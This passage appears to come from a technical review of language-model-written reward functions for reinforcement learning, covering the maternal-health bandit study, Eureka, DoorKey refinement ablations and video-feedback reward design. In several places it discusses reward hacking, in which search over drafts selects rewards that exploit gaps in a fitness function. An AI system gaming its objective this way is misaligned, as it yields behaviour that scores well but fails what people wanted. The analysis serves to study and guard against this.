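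*A Decision-Language Model (DLM) for Dynamic Restless Multi-Armed Bandit Tasks* (Behari, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses a simulation built from seven weeks of anonymised records of 7,668 mothers, with 48 mothers drawn for each run. Only 20% of the mothers had a live call or similar contact in that time. The records therefore contain no direct evidence of how the other 6,100 or so would respond to one.

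### Sixteen requests with hidden rewards

Behari and colleagues had Gemini Pro, an early Google model that newer ones have long overtaken, write rewards for 16 requests. Each asks for a slight preference for some group, such as the oldest mothers or Hindi speakers. For each request the team kept a hidden intended reward of the form

0.1s + 2s × (1 if the mother is in the target group, otherwise 0)

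so a listening mother in the group is worth 2.1 points and any other listening mother 0.1.

Gemini wrote two reward functions from a prompt containing the request, a numbered list of features and a worked example. The system trained a policy on each function and reported how listening was distributed among the mothers, such as the share from each age band. Gemini picked the function whose outcome best fitted the request, and the system added it to the next round's prompt. The team calls this reflection and ran two rounds of it, without ever giving Gemini the hidden reward.

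The score for a policy is

(R − R_random) / (R_intended − R_random)

where R is what the policy earns under the hidden reward, R_random is what random calls earn, and R_intended is what a policy trained on the hidden reward itself earns. Random calls therefore score 0 and the intended reward scores 1.

The old fixed reward averaged 0.57 (standard error 0.027), one-shot rewards 0.87 (0.008) and rewards after reflection 0.93 (0.006). The results for individual requests average slightly lower, at 0.85 for one-shot rewards and 0.92 after reflection, perhaps because the headline figures leave out extreme runs. Calling nobody scored −0.06, so random calls achieved almost nothing, and nearly all the benefit came from calling the right people.

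These scores are good, and they come from a much larger sample than most of the earlier prompt experiments used. Each request had 200 runs, and the reported standard errors are about what 200 separate drafts would produce.

Reflection clearly helped on eight of the 16 requests and lowered the average on four. On one of those four, a request to favour both the youngest and the oldest mothers, the score fell from 1.00 to 0.92, a drop unlikely to be due to chance. Some of the gain on other requests may come from having more drafts to choose from rather than from better revisions.

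### Which features Gemini picked

The team also compared the features in each draft with those in the hidden reward. Precision is the share of the draft's features that the hidden reward also uses. Recall is the share of the hidden reward's features that appear in the draft. For "the oldest", the hidden reward uses only the 51–60 age band. A draft that rewards both 41–50 and 51–60 has a recall of 1, because it includes that band, and a precision of one half, because only one of its two bands is in the hidden reward. Gemini's one-shot drafts for this request averaged 0.72 recall and 0.49 precision.

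| Group to favour | Precision, one-shot | Precision after reflection | Score, old reward | Score, one-shot | Score after reflection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oldest mothers | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.41 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| Hindi speakers | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.98 |
| Low education | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| Early and late workers | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.81 | 0.87 |
| Women without their own phone | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.50 | 0.87 | 0.97 |
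| "Technical challenges" | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.64 | 0.79 | 0.92 |

Behari and colleagues describe precision and recall as consistently high, which is generous, since one-shot precision was below one half on eight of the 16 requests. Precision and recall are also a poor guide to how well the calls turned out. The drafts for Hindi speakers nearly always had the right feature and the drafts for "technical challenges" almost never did, yet both scored 0.79.

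Part of the reason is that the measure can give a correct function a low score. To identify women without their own phone, the hidden reward uses two features, one for a phone owned by the husband and one for a phone owned by the family. The feature list also includes one for a phone owned by the woman. If every phone has one of these three owners, a draft that rewards mothers who don't own their phone picks out the same people as the hidden reward. But if it does this by checking that the third feature is false, its precision and recall are both zero, because it uses neither of the hidden reward's features. This would explain how drafts with a precision of 0.07 reached a score of 0.87, although the team does not print any of those drafts.

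In other cases the hidden reward is based on a strange interpretation of the request. When the request is to favour mothers who work early in the morning and late at night, the reward favours those who want calls between 8:30 and 10:30 a.m. or between 12:30 and 3:30 p.m. A model that picked the earliest and latest calling times would have a precision of one half, even though its choice is sensible.

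### A request that left the group open

The vaguest of the 16 requests to Gemini was to "infer technical challenges in reaching the phone" and give slight preference to the mothers who might be at risk. The hidden reward was the same as the one for women without their own phone. Nothing in the request indicated this, and a person could just as easily have thought of poor reception or illiteracy.

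The team prints one draft from before reflection and one from after it:

- One-shot: 0.1s + 1.5s × (illiterate, or husband's phone, or wants evening calls)
- After reflection: 0.1s + 2s × (husband's phone, and affiliated with an NGO, ARMMAN or a "PHC")

The three affiliations add up to 100% in the team's printed outcome summaries, so the extra condition in the later draft probably excludes nobody. If so, the rows below give the reward for a mother who is listening. They assume that she can read and wants daytime calls unless otherwise stated.

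| Mother | Intended | One-shot | After reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses her husband's phone | 2.1 | 1.6 | 2.1 |
| Uses the family's phone | 2.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Has her own phone, illiterate | 0.1 | 1.6 | 0.1 |
| Has her own phone | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Reflection fixed one mistake by removing the bonus for illiterate mothers with their own phones. It did not fix the other, and mothers who use a family phone still get almost no weight. Even so, precision fell from one third to one quarter because the useless affiliation condition adds three features. Both drafts are also much better than typical ones. Average precision was 0.04, so at most about one draft in eight can have been as precise as the printed one-shot function.

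Behari and colleagues suggest that the policies still scored 0.79 and then 0.92 because Gemini found features that correlate with the intended ones. For example, if 9% of all mothers but 30% of illiterate mothers used somebody else's phone, a policy rewarded for calling illiterate mothers would reach the intended group about three times as often as random calls would. The old reward had already scored 0.64 on this request without favouring anybody, and some drafts may have used the feature for the woman's own phone in reverse. The team didn't measure the correlations, so nobody can tell how much each of these contributed.

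The error in the features belongs to the writing stage, because it was in the code before training began, but the request gave Gemini very little to go on. The feedback better explains why reflection didn't fix the error. In one printed run, Gemini chose between two drafts. The first gave a bonus to mothers aged 31 to 50 who use a husband's or family phone. The second gave large bonuses to mothers under 31, a smaller one for speaking Gujarati and the smallest for a family phone. Gemini chose the second, and the team presents this as a failure of reflection.

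However, the two drafts led to almost identical outcomes. Mothers who use somebody else's phone accounted for 65.3% of all listening with the draft Gemini rejected and 66.2% with the one it chose. No other share differed by much more than a percentage point. On this evidence, Gemini's choice was reasonable, or at least no worse than choosing at random.

The summaries count all listening, including that of mothers who would have listened anyway. A mother who never misses a message adds to her group's share under any reward function. Subtracting the results of a simulation with no calls would isolate the effect of the calls, and the team had already run one to score a policy of calling nobody.

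All 16 requests were in English. The people most likely to type such requests are health workers, and *PRIORITY2REWARD* (Verma, Nguyen and colleagues) presents an application for them. Many of them would presumably prefer an Indian language. *Multilinguality in LLM-Designed Reward Functions for Restless Bandits* (Parthasarathy, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025) examines the effect of the prompt's language on performance and fairness.

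### How much is "slightly"?

The requests use the word "slightly", but the hidden rewards make a favoured mother count 21 times as much as any other, which no reader could guess from the wording. For the request about the oldest mothers, the team prints a one-shot draft with a ratio of 1.67 to 1 and a draft after reflection with a ratio of 1.2 to 1. Both fit "slightly" far better than the hidden reward. The old reward, with a ratio of 1 to 1, scored only 0.41 on this request, so the average of 0.99 after reflection probably comes mostly from drafts with much stronger weights.

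Gemini could have got stronger weights from the prompt. The prompt's worked example answers a request for older and richer mothers with 0.1s + 2s × (older and rich), which has the same form and weights as all 16 hidden rewards. Several of the printed drafts copy both exactly, including one that Gemini selected for the oldest mothers. The scores are therefore weak evidence of whether a language model can turn a word like "slightly" into a sensible number. They suggest, though, that an example in the prompt can set the weights for a series of unrelated requests.

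Hindi speakers are the clearest case where the study can't separate the two stages. Every one-shot draft included the right feature, yet the average score of 0.79 (standard error 0.058) was not clearly above the old reward's 0.71. The weights may have been too weak, which would be a writing error, or the training may have failed, since each policy had only 500 simulated steps per mother to learn from. Training several policies on the same function, as Wang and colleagues did on DoorKey, would separate the two explanations. Behari and colleagues report only the score after both stages, not the proxy returns that would show whether a policy was exploiting its reward. They also prove that a loop like theirs can find good weights, but under assumptions that exclude both problems.

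### Two groups in one request

Drafts that contained all the intended features did not always combine them as intended. The share that did ranged from 62% to 90% across the requests with several features.

Verma, Boehmer and colleagues (2024), in *Balancing Act*, give a small example. A request says to prioritise people with A = 0 and prioritise people with B = 1. A model could write this as a product, s × (1 − A) × B, or as a sum, s × (1 − A) + s × B. Each person in the good state, such as a listening mother, is then worth:

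| Person | Product | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| A = 0, B = 1 (both groups) | 1 | 2 |
| A = 0, B = 0 (first group only) | 0 | 1 |
| A = 1, B = 1 (second group only) | 0 | 1 |
| A = 1, B = 0 (neither) | 0 | 0 |

Under the product, a mother in only one of the groups gets zero weight, the same as a mother in neither. Suppose a call would add 0.2 weeks of listening for a mother in both groups and 0.5 weeks for a mother in one. Under the sum, the calls are worth 0.4 and 0.5, so the mother in one group gets the call. Under the product, they are worth 0.2 and 0, so the mother in both groups gets it.

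"Low-income and older mothers" can mean mothers who are both or mothers who are either. The language model picks one reading at the writing stage, and the person may never notice. The prompt can also influence this choice. Verma and colleagues' prompt for the charity includes a worked example for people who are "older and rich", in which the answer multiplies the two features. That is correct for the example, but the 12 two-group requests in their experiment ask for two separate priorities. One of their sample prompts asks for a focus on young mothers and also on mothers with little education, but both of the candidate functions shown require a mother to be young and have little education.

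The same appendix contains a plainer mistake. Gemini was asked to favour young mothers but rewarded feature 7, which in that prompt's list stands for mothers who completed sixth to ninth grade. In Behari and colleagues' longer list, feature 7 is the youngest age band, so the printed answer may be left over from an earlier version of the prompt. If not, this is the same kind of error as the mixed-up action numbers in DoorKey.

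Better code can't resolve every conflict. If the two groups don't overlap at all, each call helps only one of them, and the request doesn't say how to divide the calls. The conflict is in the request itself, and any reward function will lead to some division.

Verma and colleagues tested Gemini Pro's reward functions in a simulation of 2,100 mothers, with 210 calls a week for 12 weeks and age, income and education as the features. They used the Whittle index instead of a trained policy, which removed most of the noise from training. Gemini wrote and selected rewards roughly as it had in Behari and colleagues' study. Verma and colleagues then measured how much each favoured group's listening changed compared with the old reward.

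Across 180 combinations of request and simulated population, the changes for the two favoured groups added up to an average gain of 6.2%. But the group that did worse of the two lost an average of 5.3%. Its members listened less than they would have with no request, even though the request had named them as a priority. In many cases, Gemini also passed over a better draft that was at least as good for both groups. Those failures came from Gemini's choice among its own drafts, not from the request or the planner.

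### A group that nobody mentioned

When the request was to prioritise low-income mothers, Gemini selected a reward that raised the benefit to them but also lowered the benefit to highly educated mothers, although the request had not mentioned education.

The number of calls is fixed, so an extra call to one mother means one fewer for another. Suppose graduates get 40 of the 210 weekly calls under the old reward and make up 5% of low-income mothers. If the planner then spreads all its calls evenly over low-income mothers, graduates get about 10. The reward function can cause this drop without containing a term for education.

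The loss arises when the planner maximises the reward, which in this study takes the place of the training stage, and even a perfect optimiser would cause it. Whether it counts as a bias depends on what the person wanted. Somebody who asks to favour the poor may be happy for graduates to get fewer calls, in which case nothing has gone wrong. If the person did care about graduates, the request and the code both left out part of the intended reward. Verma and colleagues had no health worker's view on this, so their data can't be used to tell whether the person would accept the side effect. They also don't compare Gemini's function with an ideal reward for low-income mothers, which would show how much of the loss was avoidable.

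The size of the loss also depends on an assumption about how well calls work. Real calls were too rare to estimate their effects reliably, so the team generated the effects from a formula based on age, income and education. In one of the three datasets, calls work far better for educated mothers than for others, so moving calls away from educated mothers is bound to cause a large loss.

Total listening was also 6.2% lower with the rewards Gemini selected for the requested priorities than with the old reward. Favouring a group that responds less to calls will always reduce total listening, but the person typing the request cannot see by how much. *VORTEX* (2025), a later method for this problem, has a language model repeatedly adjust the reward to balance the original objective against the stated preferences.

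### Choosing a reward by a stated rule

Verma and colleagues' remedy is to have the language model write reward functions but not choose between them. Gemini writes 20 reward functions for a request. A separate program scores each one on every part of the request, and a rule that the user picks in advance uses those scores to make the choice. The rules come from social choice theory, which studies how to combine voters' preferences. Each part of the request is treated as a voter and each reward function as a candidate.

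They test three rules, which choose the candidate with the highest sum of scores (utilitarian), the highest product (Nash) or the highest minimum (egalitarian). Take three candidates whose scores for the two groups are 10 and 1, 7 and 3, and 4 and 4. The sums are 11, 10 and 8, so the utilitarian rule picks the first candidate, whose scores are the most unequal. The products are 10, 21 and 16, so the Nash rule picks the second. The minimums are 1, 3 and 4, so the egalitarian rule picks the third, whose scores are equal. Each rule still makes a trade-off between the groups, but the user has chosen it and can look at the scores.

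To score candidates on one part of a request, such as "prioritise low-income mothers", the program has Gemini write a reward for that part alone. It then simulates the calls each candidate would lead to and scores them with this reward. A version that needs less computation asks Gemini to rate each candidate from 1 to 5. The table gives the results for the simulated charity, with standard errors in brackets.

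| How the reward was chosen | Change for both groups, added up | Change for the group that did worse |
|---|---|---|
| Single draft | −0.9% (1.4) | −7.3% (0.7) |
| Gemini selects | 6.2% (1.6) | −5.3% (0.8) |
| Simulated scores, utilitarian | 21.5% (1.8) | 2.2% (0.9) |
| Simulated scores, Nash | 20.6% (1.8) | 2.1% (0.9) |
| Simulated scores, egalitarian | 11.5% (1.6) | 2.1% (0.8) |
| Gemini's ratings, utilitarian | 8.7% (1.3) | −6.5% (0.6) |
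| Gemini's ratings, egalitarian | 8.2% (1.7) | −1.6% (0.8) |

With simulated scores, all three rules did far better than Gemini's own selection, and the group that did worse gained slightly instead of losing. This is strong evidence that good drafts were already among the candidates and that Gemini was bad at recognising them. Ratings by Gemini helped much less. Verma and colleagues say this version still beats every baseline, but with the utilitarian rule the group that did worse lost 6.5%, more than when Gemini selected a function itself.

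The egalitarian rule is disappointing in these figures because it made the outcome more equal by giving less to one group, without giving more to the other. Subtracting one column from the other gives the average gain for the group that did better, which is 19.3% under the utilitarian rule and 9.4% under the egalitarian one. The other group gained about 2% under both rules. *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier* (2025) uses the same method to produce 200 reward functions for a study of how to choose between such rules.

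The method can also protect groups outside the request by adding voters, such as one for keeping the distribution across education levels unchanged. The team measured unintended shifts with the earth mover's distance, which is roughly the amount of benefit that moved multiplied by how far it moved. Across 18 requests with one or two priorities, the extra voters cut this distance from 0.316 to 0.099. They did not reduce the favoured groups' combined gain, which was 15.4% with the extra voters and 13.1% without them.

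Asking Gemini in the selection prompt to avoid unintended shifts barely worked. The distance fell from 0.302 to 0.276, and the favoured groups' 6.8% gain became a 0.3% loss. Adding a voter for total listening did involve a trade-off. It reduced the fall in total listening from 5.4% to 3.9%, but it also reduced the favoured groups' gain from 13.1% to 8.9%.

A weakness of the method is that Gemini also writes the single-purpose rewards used to calculate the scores. If it misreads "low income" in the same way in both these rewards and the candidates, the scores will make the mistake look correct. Verma and colleagues prove that when every score is within a factor α of its true value, the chosen candidate falls short of the best one by at most 1 − α², or 19% for α = 0.9. This covers limited noise in the scores, but the best of 20 candidates may still be poor. The proof also requires positive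 scores, but a score defined as a percentage change is negative whenever a candidate harms a group. Two negative scores have a positive product, which could lead to the wrong choice under the Nash rule.

The results also depend heavily on what "low" and "high" mean. The figures in the table count only the most extreme band of each feature, such as the lowest income bracket. When Verma and colleagues counted the three most extreme bands instead, the combined change for the favoured groups was negative under every method, from −0.4% to −10.5%. They describe the trends as very similar, and the methods do rank much as before, but a health worker who meant the broader group would have been better off with the old reward. *Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health* (2025), which fine-tunes a language model to write these rewards, treats even "prioritize older individuals"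 as ambiguous. A welfare rule can't resolve this ambiguity, because the scores it uses are already based on one meaning.

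## Tests of whether iterative refinement removes the biases

Iterative refinement is the most popular remedy for bad rewards. A system trains an agent on a draft reward, reports the outcome to the language model and asks for a revision. This removes some faults, but which ones depends on what the report contains and on who decided what counts as a good outcome. One weak point is the choice among drafts. Gemini often drafted a good reward for the health charity but failed to pick it.

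### Eureka's loop

Ma and colleagues set the pattern in 2023 with *Eureka*, which used GPT-4. For each task, their system repeats five steps:

1. GPT-4 reads the task description and parts of the simulator's source code, and writes 16 reward functions.
2. The system trains an agent on each function that runs.
3. A fitness function scores each trained agent.
4. The system keeps the reward function with the best score and writes a summary of its training, which lists the fitness score and the value of each reward term at several points along the way.
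5. GPT-4 receives that function and the summary, and writes 16 new versions.

A search lasts five rounds, and the team ran five searches for each task, producing 400 reward functions per task. People supplied the fitness function in step 3 as part of the benchmark. For the 20 tasks with two robot hands, it is 1 if the agent succeeded and 0 if not.

GPT-4's final rewards matched or beat the human-written ones on all nine tasks in the Isaac set and on 15 of the 20 two-handed tasks. That is 24 of 29 tasks, or 83%, the same figure the paper gives for "outperforming" experts, so the paper seems to count ties as wins.

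To test whether revision helps, the team compared two rounds of 16 drafts with a single round of 32. The two rounds gave better reward functions on both sets of tasks. When the team cut the written summary down to the fitness scores alone, the average score on the Isaac tasks fell by 28.6%, with larger losses on the more complex robots. The summary probably helps because GPT-4 can't work out from a fitness score which term to change. If the summary shows that a penalty kept the same value throughout training, for example, the agent isn't learning to avoid it, and GPT-4 can rescale it.

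Both tests measured success with the human-written fitness function that had guided the search. Most of the generated rewards correlated only weakly with the human-written rewards, and a few correlated negatively but scored much better than them. Ma and colleagues take this as a sign that GPT-4 can discover principles that run against human intuition, but a reward that exploited a gap in the fitness function would produce the same pattern. They acknowledge that the fitness function may not fully match what people want.

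### Leaving the weights to a numerical method

Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Reward Design Process*, reran Eureka's loop with DeepSeek-V3 and found that it sometimes went backwards. Performance regressed in 23% of cases on the Isaac tasks, and in three quarters of those the model had changed only the weights. On one task it kept cycling through the same few weights and never settled. The figure for their own method was 1%. (They describe both figures as shares of tasks, which is impossible with nine tasks, so they presumably counted runs or rounds.)

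In their method, the language model chooses only the reward terms. Bayesian optimisation, a numerical technique that uses the results so far to pick the next settings to try, finds the weights. Each term also gets an uncertainty score of roughly

1 − m/K

where m is the number of the K drafts that contain a nearly identical term. The system uses these scores to skip redundant drafts before any training and to guide the search for weights.

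With the same number of simulations, agents succeeded 67.5% of the time on the two-handed tasks, compared with 46.6% for Eureka. Human-written rewards scored 45.9% on those tasks, so Eureka's lead over human-written rewards had almost disappeared in this rerun. On six robot-arm tasks, agents succeeded 79.2% of the time, compared with 44.9% for Eureka. The results tables don't include a measure of spread.

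These large gains suggest that language models are bad at tuning numbers. But the results were still scored with the supplied fitness functions, and agreement between drafts is a poor guide to whether a term belongs in the reward. If 15 of 16 drafts contain the same harmful bonus, its uncertainty is 1/16, nearly the lowest possible. The uncertainty score can therefore help detect random mistakes, but not a bias that the model repeats in every draft.

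### Where the gains on DoorKey came from

Wang and colleagues tested which parts of a refinement loop account for its effect. In their version, Claude Haiku 4.5 writes a reward function and an agent trains on it for 500 episodes. Software then sends Haiku its code, the success rate, the average reward, a fixed list of common failures, and any warnings triggered by the results. Haiku can revise the function up to three times, and the loop stops early if the agent succeeds in 95% of episodes. A new agent then trains on the final version for 3,000 episodes.

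One such run began with a DoorKey draft from Haiku that led to 29% success in its trial. The next two versions reached 67% and 78%, and the last one reached 99% after full training.

The table compares the full loop with simpler procedures. It gives average success over ten runs (nine in one case), with standard deviations in brackets where the team reports them.

| How Haiku produced the final reward | DoorKey 8×8 | KeyCorridor | UnlockPickup |
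|---|---|---|---|
| One draft | 58.3% (47.3) | 31.2% (37.1) | 15.8% (7.8) |
| One draft, with 50% more training | 57.9% | 54.8% | – |
| Best of three drafts | 92.3% | 60.1% | 24.3% |
| Revision with bare metrics | 68.6% (38.9) | 11.5% (10.1) | 6.8% (7.7) |
| Revision with metrics and the fixed list | 87.6% (30.6) | 70.7% (42.9) | – |
| Revision with metrics, list and warnings | 97.6% (3.0) | 86.7% (28.5) | 24.3% (10.3) |

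The full loop's gains over a single draft on DoorKey and KeyCorridor are too large to be due to chance. Extra training explains none of the gain on DoorKey and at most part of the gain on KeyCorridor.

Merely asking Haiku to try again explains little of the effect of refinement. In the bare-metrics condition, Haiku received its code, the success rate, the average reward, and a note that the results were suboptimal. On UnlockPickup, the rewards it revised from this feedback did 9 points worse than single drafts, a difference of about two and a half standard errors.

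Restoring the fixed list brought back most of the improvement. The list warns against flooding, mixed-up action numbers and weak bonuses, and recommends tracking the agent's position. The warnings about the particular run added 10 points on DoorKey and 16 on KeyCorridor, but both intervals include zero. A single failed run, which ended at 1% success, accounts for nearly all of the DoorKey gap. The other nine average (876 − 1)/9, or 97.2%, practically the same as the full loop.

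Much of the apparent learning from feedback comes from human knowledge about likely mistakes, which Wang and colleagues gathered by studying failed drafts. A person could put the same knowledge into the first prompt.

### The same comparison with a better first prompt

Wang and colleagues then gave three models the full documentation and design advice from the start, and compared each first draft with its refined version over ten runs.

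| Model | Task | First draft | Refined | Change in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | DoorKey 8×8 | 79.2% (41.8) | 94.6% (6.3) | +15.4 (−5.5 to 43.8) |
| Haiku 4.5 | KeyCorridor | 52.1% (44.3) | 46.5% (37.5) | −5.6 (−40.3 to 30.5) |
| Opus 5 | DoorKey 8×8 | 91.1% (28.1) | 99.9% (0.3) | +8.8 (−0.3 to 26.7) |
| Opus 5 | KeyCorridor | 84.2% (21.8) | 99.9% (0.3) | +15.7 (3.7 to 29.4) |
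| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DoorKey 8×8 | 99.5% (1.6) | 99.6% (0.7) | +0.1 (−0.8 to 1.3) |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | KeyCorridor | 62.7% (39.9) | 77.9% (37.4) | +15.2 (−25.1 to 51.9) |

The average change was about 8 points, compared with 39 and 55 points in the main experiment. None of the six changes remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

The p-value of 0.75 for Opus 5 on KeyCorridor is weaker evidence against refinement than it appears. Refinement improved four runs and left six unchanged. The test calculates how often an average change at least this large, in either direction, would appear if each improvement were equally likely to have been a loss. Four improvements have 2⁴ = 16 possible patterns of signs, and two of them, all gains and all losses, are this extreme. The smallest possible p-value is therefore 2/16 = 0.125, which the correction multiplies by six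 to give the reported 0.75. With six ties, the test could not have reached significance even without the correction. Refinement may still benefit Opus 5, but the experiment gives no support for a large benefit across models.

The KeyCorridor results also show how unstable the headline result is. Haiku's refined rewards averaged 86.7% in the main experiment, but 46.5% here with a better prompt. Wang and colleagues ran the standard loop on this puzzle several more times while testing other settings, with three to five runs each time, and got averages of 71%, 55%, 53%, 40% and 35%. The true average is probably closer to 50% than to 87%.

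### Choosing among drafts instead of revising them

The simplest rival to refinement is to write three separate drafts, give each a short trial and keep the best one. On DoorKey this raised success to 92.3%, close to what simple arithmetic predicts. If 58.3% of drafts work and the rest fail completely, the chance that at least one of three works is

1 − (1 − 0.583)³ ≈ 0.93.

Selection tied with refinement on UnlockPickup and did worse on KeyCorridor, though with only ten runs, the KeyCorridor difference could be due to chance. Wang and colleagues also tried a small version of Eureka's search, in which Haiku wrote two drafts and then two revisions of the better one, with no warnings. This search used the same number of model calls and training episodes as the diagnostic loop. Its averages were higher on both puzzles (98.4% against 94.6%, and 61.7% against 46.5%), but these differences could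 also be due to chance.

Selection only accepts a reward function that has done well in a trial, and this advantage may explain these results. In the diagnostic loop, Haiku's third revision goes into full training without a trial, so nothing screens out a bad final edit.

### When feedback makes the code worse

On HalfCheetah and Hopper, Wang and colleagues' check for reward hacking gave a false alarm in every round, and Haiku responded by removing terms that had been helping. The team calls this a systematic failure, and the code supports that description, but the changes in the agents' scores are indistinguishable from noise. On HalfCheetah, the average score went from 2,190 (standard deviation 405) with single drafts to 2,040 (685) after the mistaken revisions, and on Hopper it went from 485 (101) to 525 (161).

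For these tasks, the team replaced the faulty check with one that warns when returns fall or stop rising during a trial, and the false alarms stopped. Six runs of each task then averaged 2,215 and 472, so a more accurate warning didn't clearly improve the agents either.

The team also suspects false alarms on KeyCorridor, because success rose from 71% to 100% when they switched off the hacking check. That comparison used three runs per condition. In the same experiment, success fell from 71% to 18% when they switched off a check for stalled learning, even though that check can't trigger in a 500-episode trial. Since the average can move 53 points when nothing has changed, the 29-point rise isn't evidence of false alarms.

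Refinement also undid only part of the harm from first drafts. On LavaGap, where Haiku's drafts cut success from 64.4% to 38.2%, the refined rewards raised it to 54.4%. On FourRooms, they recovered about half of the loss. The loop never trains an agent on the task's own reward for comparison, so Haiku received no evidence that leaving that reward unchanged would have been better.

### A proof that refinement converges

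Behari and colleagues offer a mathematical argument for expecting refinement to work. They write the reward as a weighted sum of features and call the intended weights w*. V(w, w*) is how highly the language model rates the outcome of training with weights w. Their key assumption, monotonicity, is that if every weight in v is at least as close to its intended value as the matching weight in u, then

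V(v, w*) ≥ V(u, w*).

Behari and colleagues prove that a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, can search for the intended weights one at a time, with a number of trials proportional to the number of weights. The proof assumes monotonicity, which means that moving the weights towards the intended ones never makes the outcome look worse. Under this assumption, the best value for one weight doesn't depend on the others. The proof also restricts each weight to powers of some number, such as 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100. With five options each, two weights take ten trials instead of the 25 needed to check every combination.

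They prove that such a network exists, but not that Gemini is one. They also assume the model has already picked the right features, which it often hadn't. And in their experiment, they allowed Gemini only four drafts per request, too few even for the ten-trial search.

Monotonicity itself fails for the rewards in their own study. The intended weights there are 0.1 for any listening mother and an extra 2 for a favoured one, a ratio of 21 to 1. Weights of 1 and 20 keep the ratio at 21 to 1 and lead to exactly the same phone calls. Weights of 1 and 2 reduce it to 3 to 1. Yet weight by weight, 1 and 2 are at least as close to the intended values as 1 and 20 are:

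| Weights | Distance from 0.1 | Distance from 2 | Favoured mother counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 20 | 0.9 | 18 | 21 times as much |
| 1 and 2 | 0.9 | 0 | 3 times as much |

The assumption therefore requires Gemini to rate the 3-to-1 outcome at least as highly as the ideal one. That can only happen if the feedback is too coarse to distinguish the two, and such feedback can't be used to find the right weights. Fixing the first weight at 0.1 and searching only for the second would avoid this problem, but it wouldn't help when very different drafts lead to almost identical outcome summaries, as in one of the printed runs. In the experiment, refinement raised the average score from 0.87 to 0.93, so the feedback was useful even though it didn't meet the proof's conditions.

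### What the feedback leaves out

Iterative refinement can correct an error in a reward function only if the feedback shows it. If a correct reward function and an incorrect one lead to the same feedback, the language model has no basis for choosing the correct one. If the incorrect one leads to better feedback, refinement will favor it.

A longer search makes this worse. Suppose each draft has a 10% chance of exploiting a gap in the fitness function and thereby getting the top score. The best of 16 drafts then has an 81% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁶) of being an exploit, and the best of 80 is almost certain to be one. More drafts also raised the chance of a high score on DoorKey, which is why the best of three did so well there. But that score measured whether the agent had reached the goal, which is what people wanted, so a high score indicated a good reward.

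Organising the drafts as a tree may find a high score sooner, but whether a high score means good behaviour still depends on where the score comes from. *R²E* (2026) lists this tree search among several successors to Eureka, along with a method that ranks agents as chess players are ranked, partly from human judgements. It criticises the earlier methods for searching inefficiently because they treat the model as a random generator of drafts.

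Some systems do without a supplied fitness function. Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) point out in *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* that writing one can be as hard as writing the reward. In their system, GPT-4o writes the rewards, and GPT-4.1 watches videos of the trained agents and picks the better of each pair. Using the trajectory alignment coefficient, the system also checks later drafts against those preferences and discards some before training. One author comments on the best agent in each round. The resulting agents raced competitively against GT Sophy, a champion-level agent with a reward that experts had refined over a long time. The detailed racing statistics cover only the best five of ten searches.

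This is impressive for a task with no simple formula, but if GPT-4.1 picks the wrong behaviour as better in the first round, the system will discard drafts that conflict with that choice in every later round.

In *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025), the language model writes the performance measures as well as the reward. As with Gemini's scores for the health charity, a single misreading can then spoil both the reward and the test. According to the survey *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* (2026), reward hacking is harder to deal with when robots generate their own objectives instead of having a human specify them.

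### Feedback from recorded behaviour

If thin feedback is the problem, richer feedback should help. *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that it does. The paper's system, RDA, uses GPT-5 to split an instruction into subtasks and write a reward term for each. After training, GPT-5 watches videos of the agent, scores each subtask from 0 to 1 and explains what went wrong. The system keeps the draft with the highest average score, and GPT-5 revises both the subtasks and the code.

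In one task, a simulated humanoid has to walk up to a package, stand behind it and push it to a target while staying in contact. Within two rounds, the agent delivered the package every time, but by leaning its torso on the box. A loop that measured only delivery would have had nothing left to improve. GPT-5 detected the weak hand contact and changed the code to scale the reward for forward motion by the contact score of whichever hand was touching less. If the left hand scores 0.9 and the right 0.1, the forward reward drops to a tenth of its full value, whereas using their average would only halve it. Over the remaining rounds, the score for following the instruction rose from 0.30 to 0.68, while Eureka's reward reached 0.28 and the human-written one 0.08.

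Lee and colleagues tested RDA and Eureka with the same model, budget and instructions, using three seeds per task. The alignment score below measures how well the behaviour fits the instruction, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Reward | Alignment, 12 robot-arm tasks | Success | Alignment, 4 humanoid tasks | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.25 | 0.08 |
| Eureka | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.47 | slightly above RDA's |
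| RDA | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.42 |

On the short robot-arm tasks, video made little difference. On the humanoid tasks, it made behaviour match the instructions much more closely but slightly lowered the success rate. When the team added RDA's parts to Eureka one at a time on two tasks, video analysis raised alignment from 0.35 to 0.82. Splitting the instruction into subtasks then raised alignment only to 0.84, but it raised the success rate from 0.83 to 1.

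The weakness of these results is that another model from the same company, GPT-4.1, assigned the alignment scores from five videos of each agent. RDA's search selects for behaviour that looks right to one video model, and a similar model then grades it, whereas Eureka's search had no such target. Both models may miss the same problems, such as forces that aren't visible in video. Human ratings would show how much of the gap is real, although whether an agent throws or pushes a package is hardly subjective.

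RDA also depends heavily on choosing among several drafts. With one draft per round instead of eight, alignment on the two test tasks fell from 0.84 to 0.46 and success fell from 1 to 0.20. Some conflicts remained despite accurate feedback. On a basketball task, the reward for catching the ball kept discouraging the agent from throwing it.

### Whether fixing one flaw creates another

Each revision changes what the agent can exploit. Yang and colleagues note in their survey of reinforcement learning for language models that every added shaping term gives the policy something new to exploit. Removing a term can also expose an existing exploit. For example, a DoorKey reward might give 0.02 for each forward step and 0.01 for each step holding the key. Suppose a revision deletes the forward-step bonus because the agent walks in circles. An agent standing next to the goal at step 50 can then collect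 0.93 by finishing, but staying put with the key earns more, up to 0.01 × 0.99/(1 − 0.99) = 0.99 with a discount factor of 0.99.

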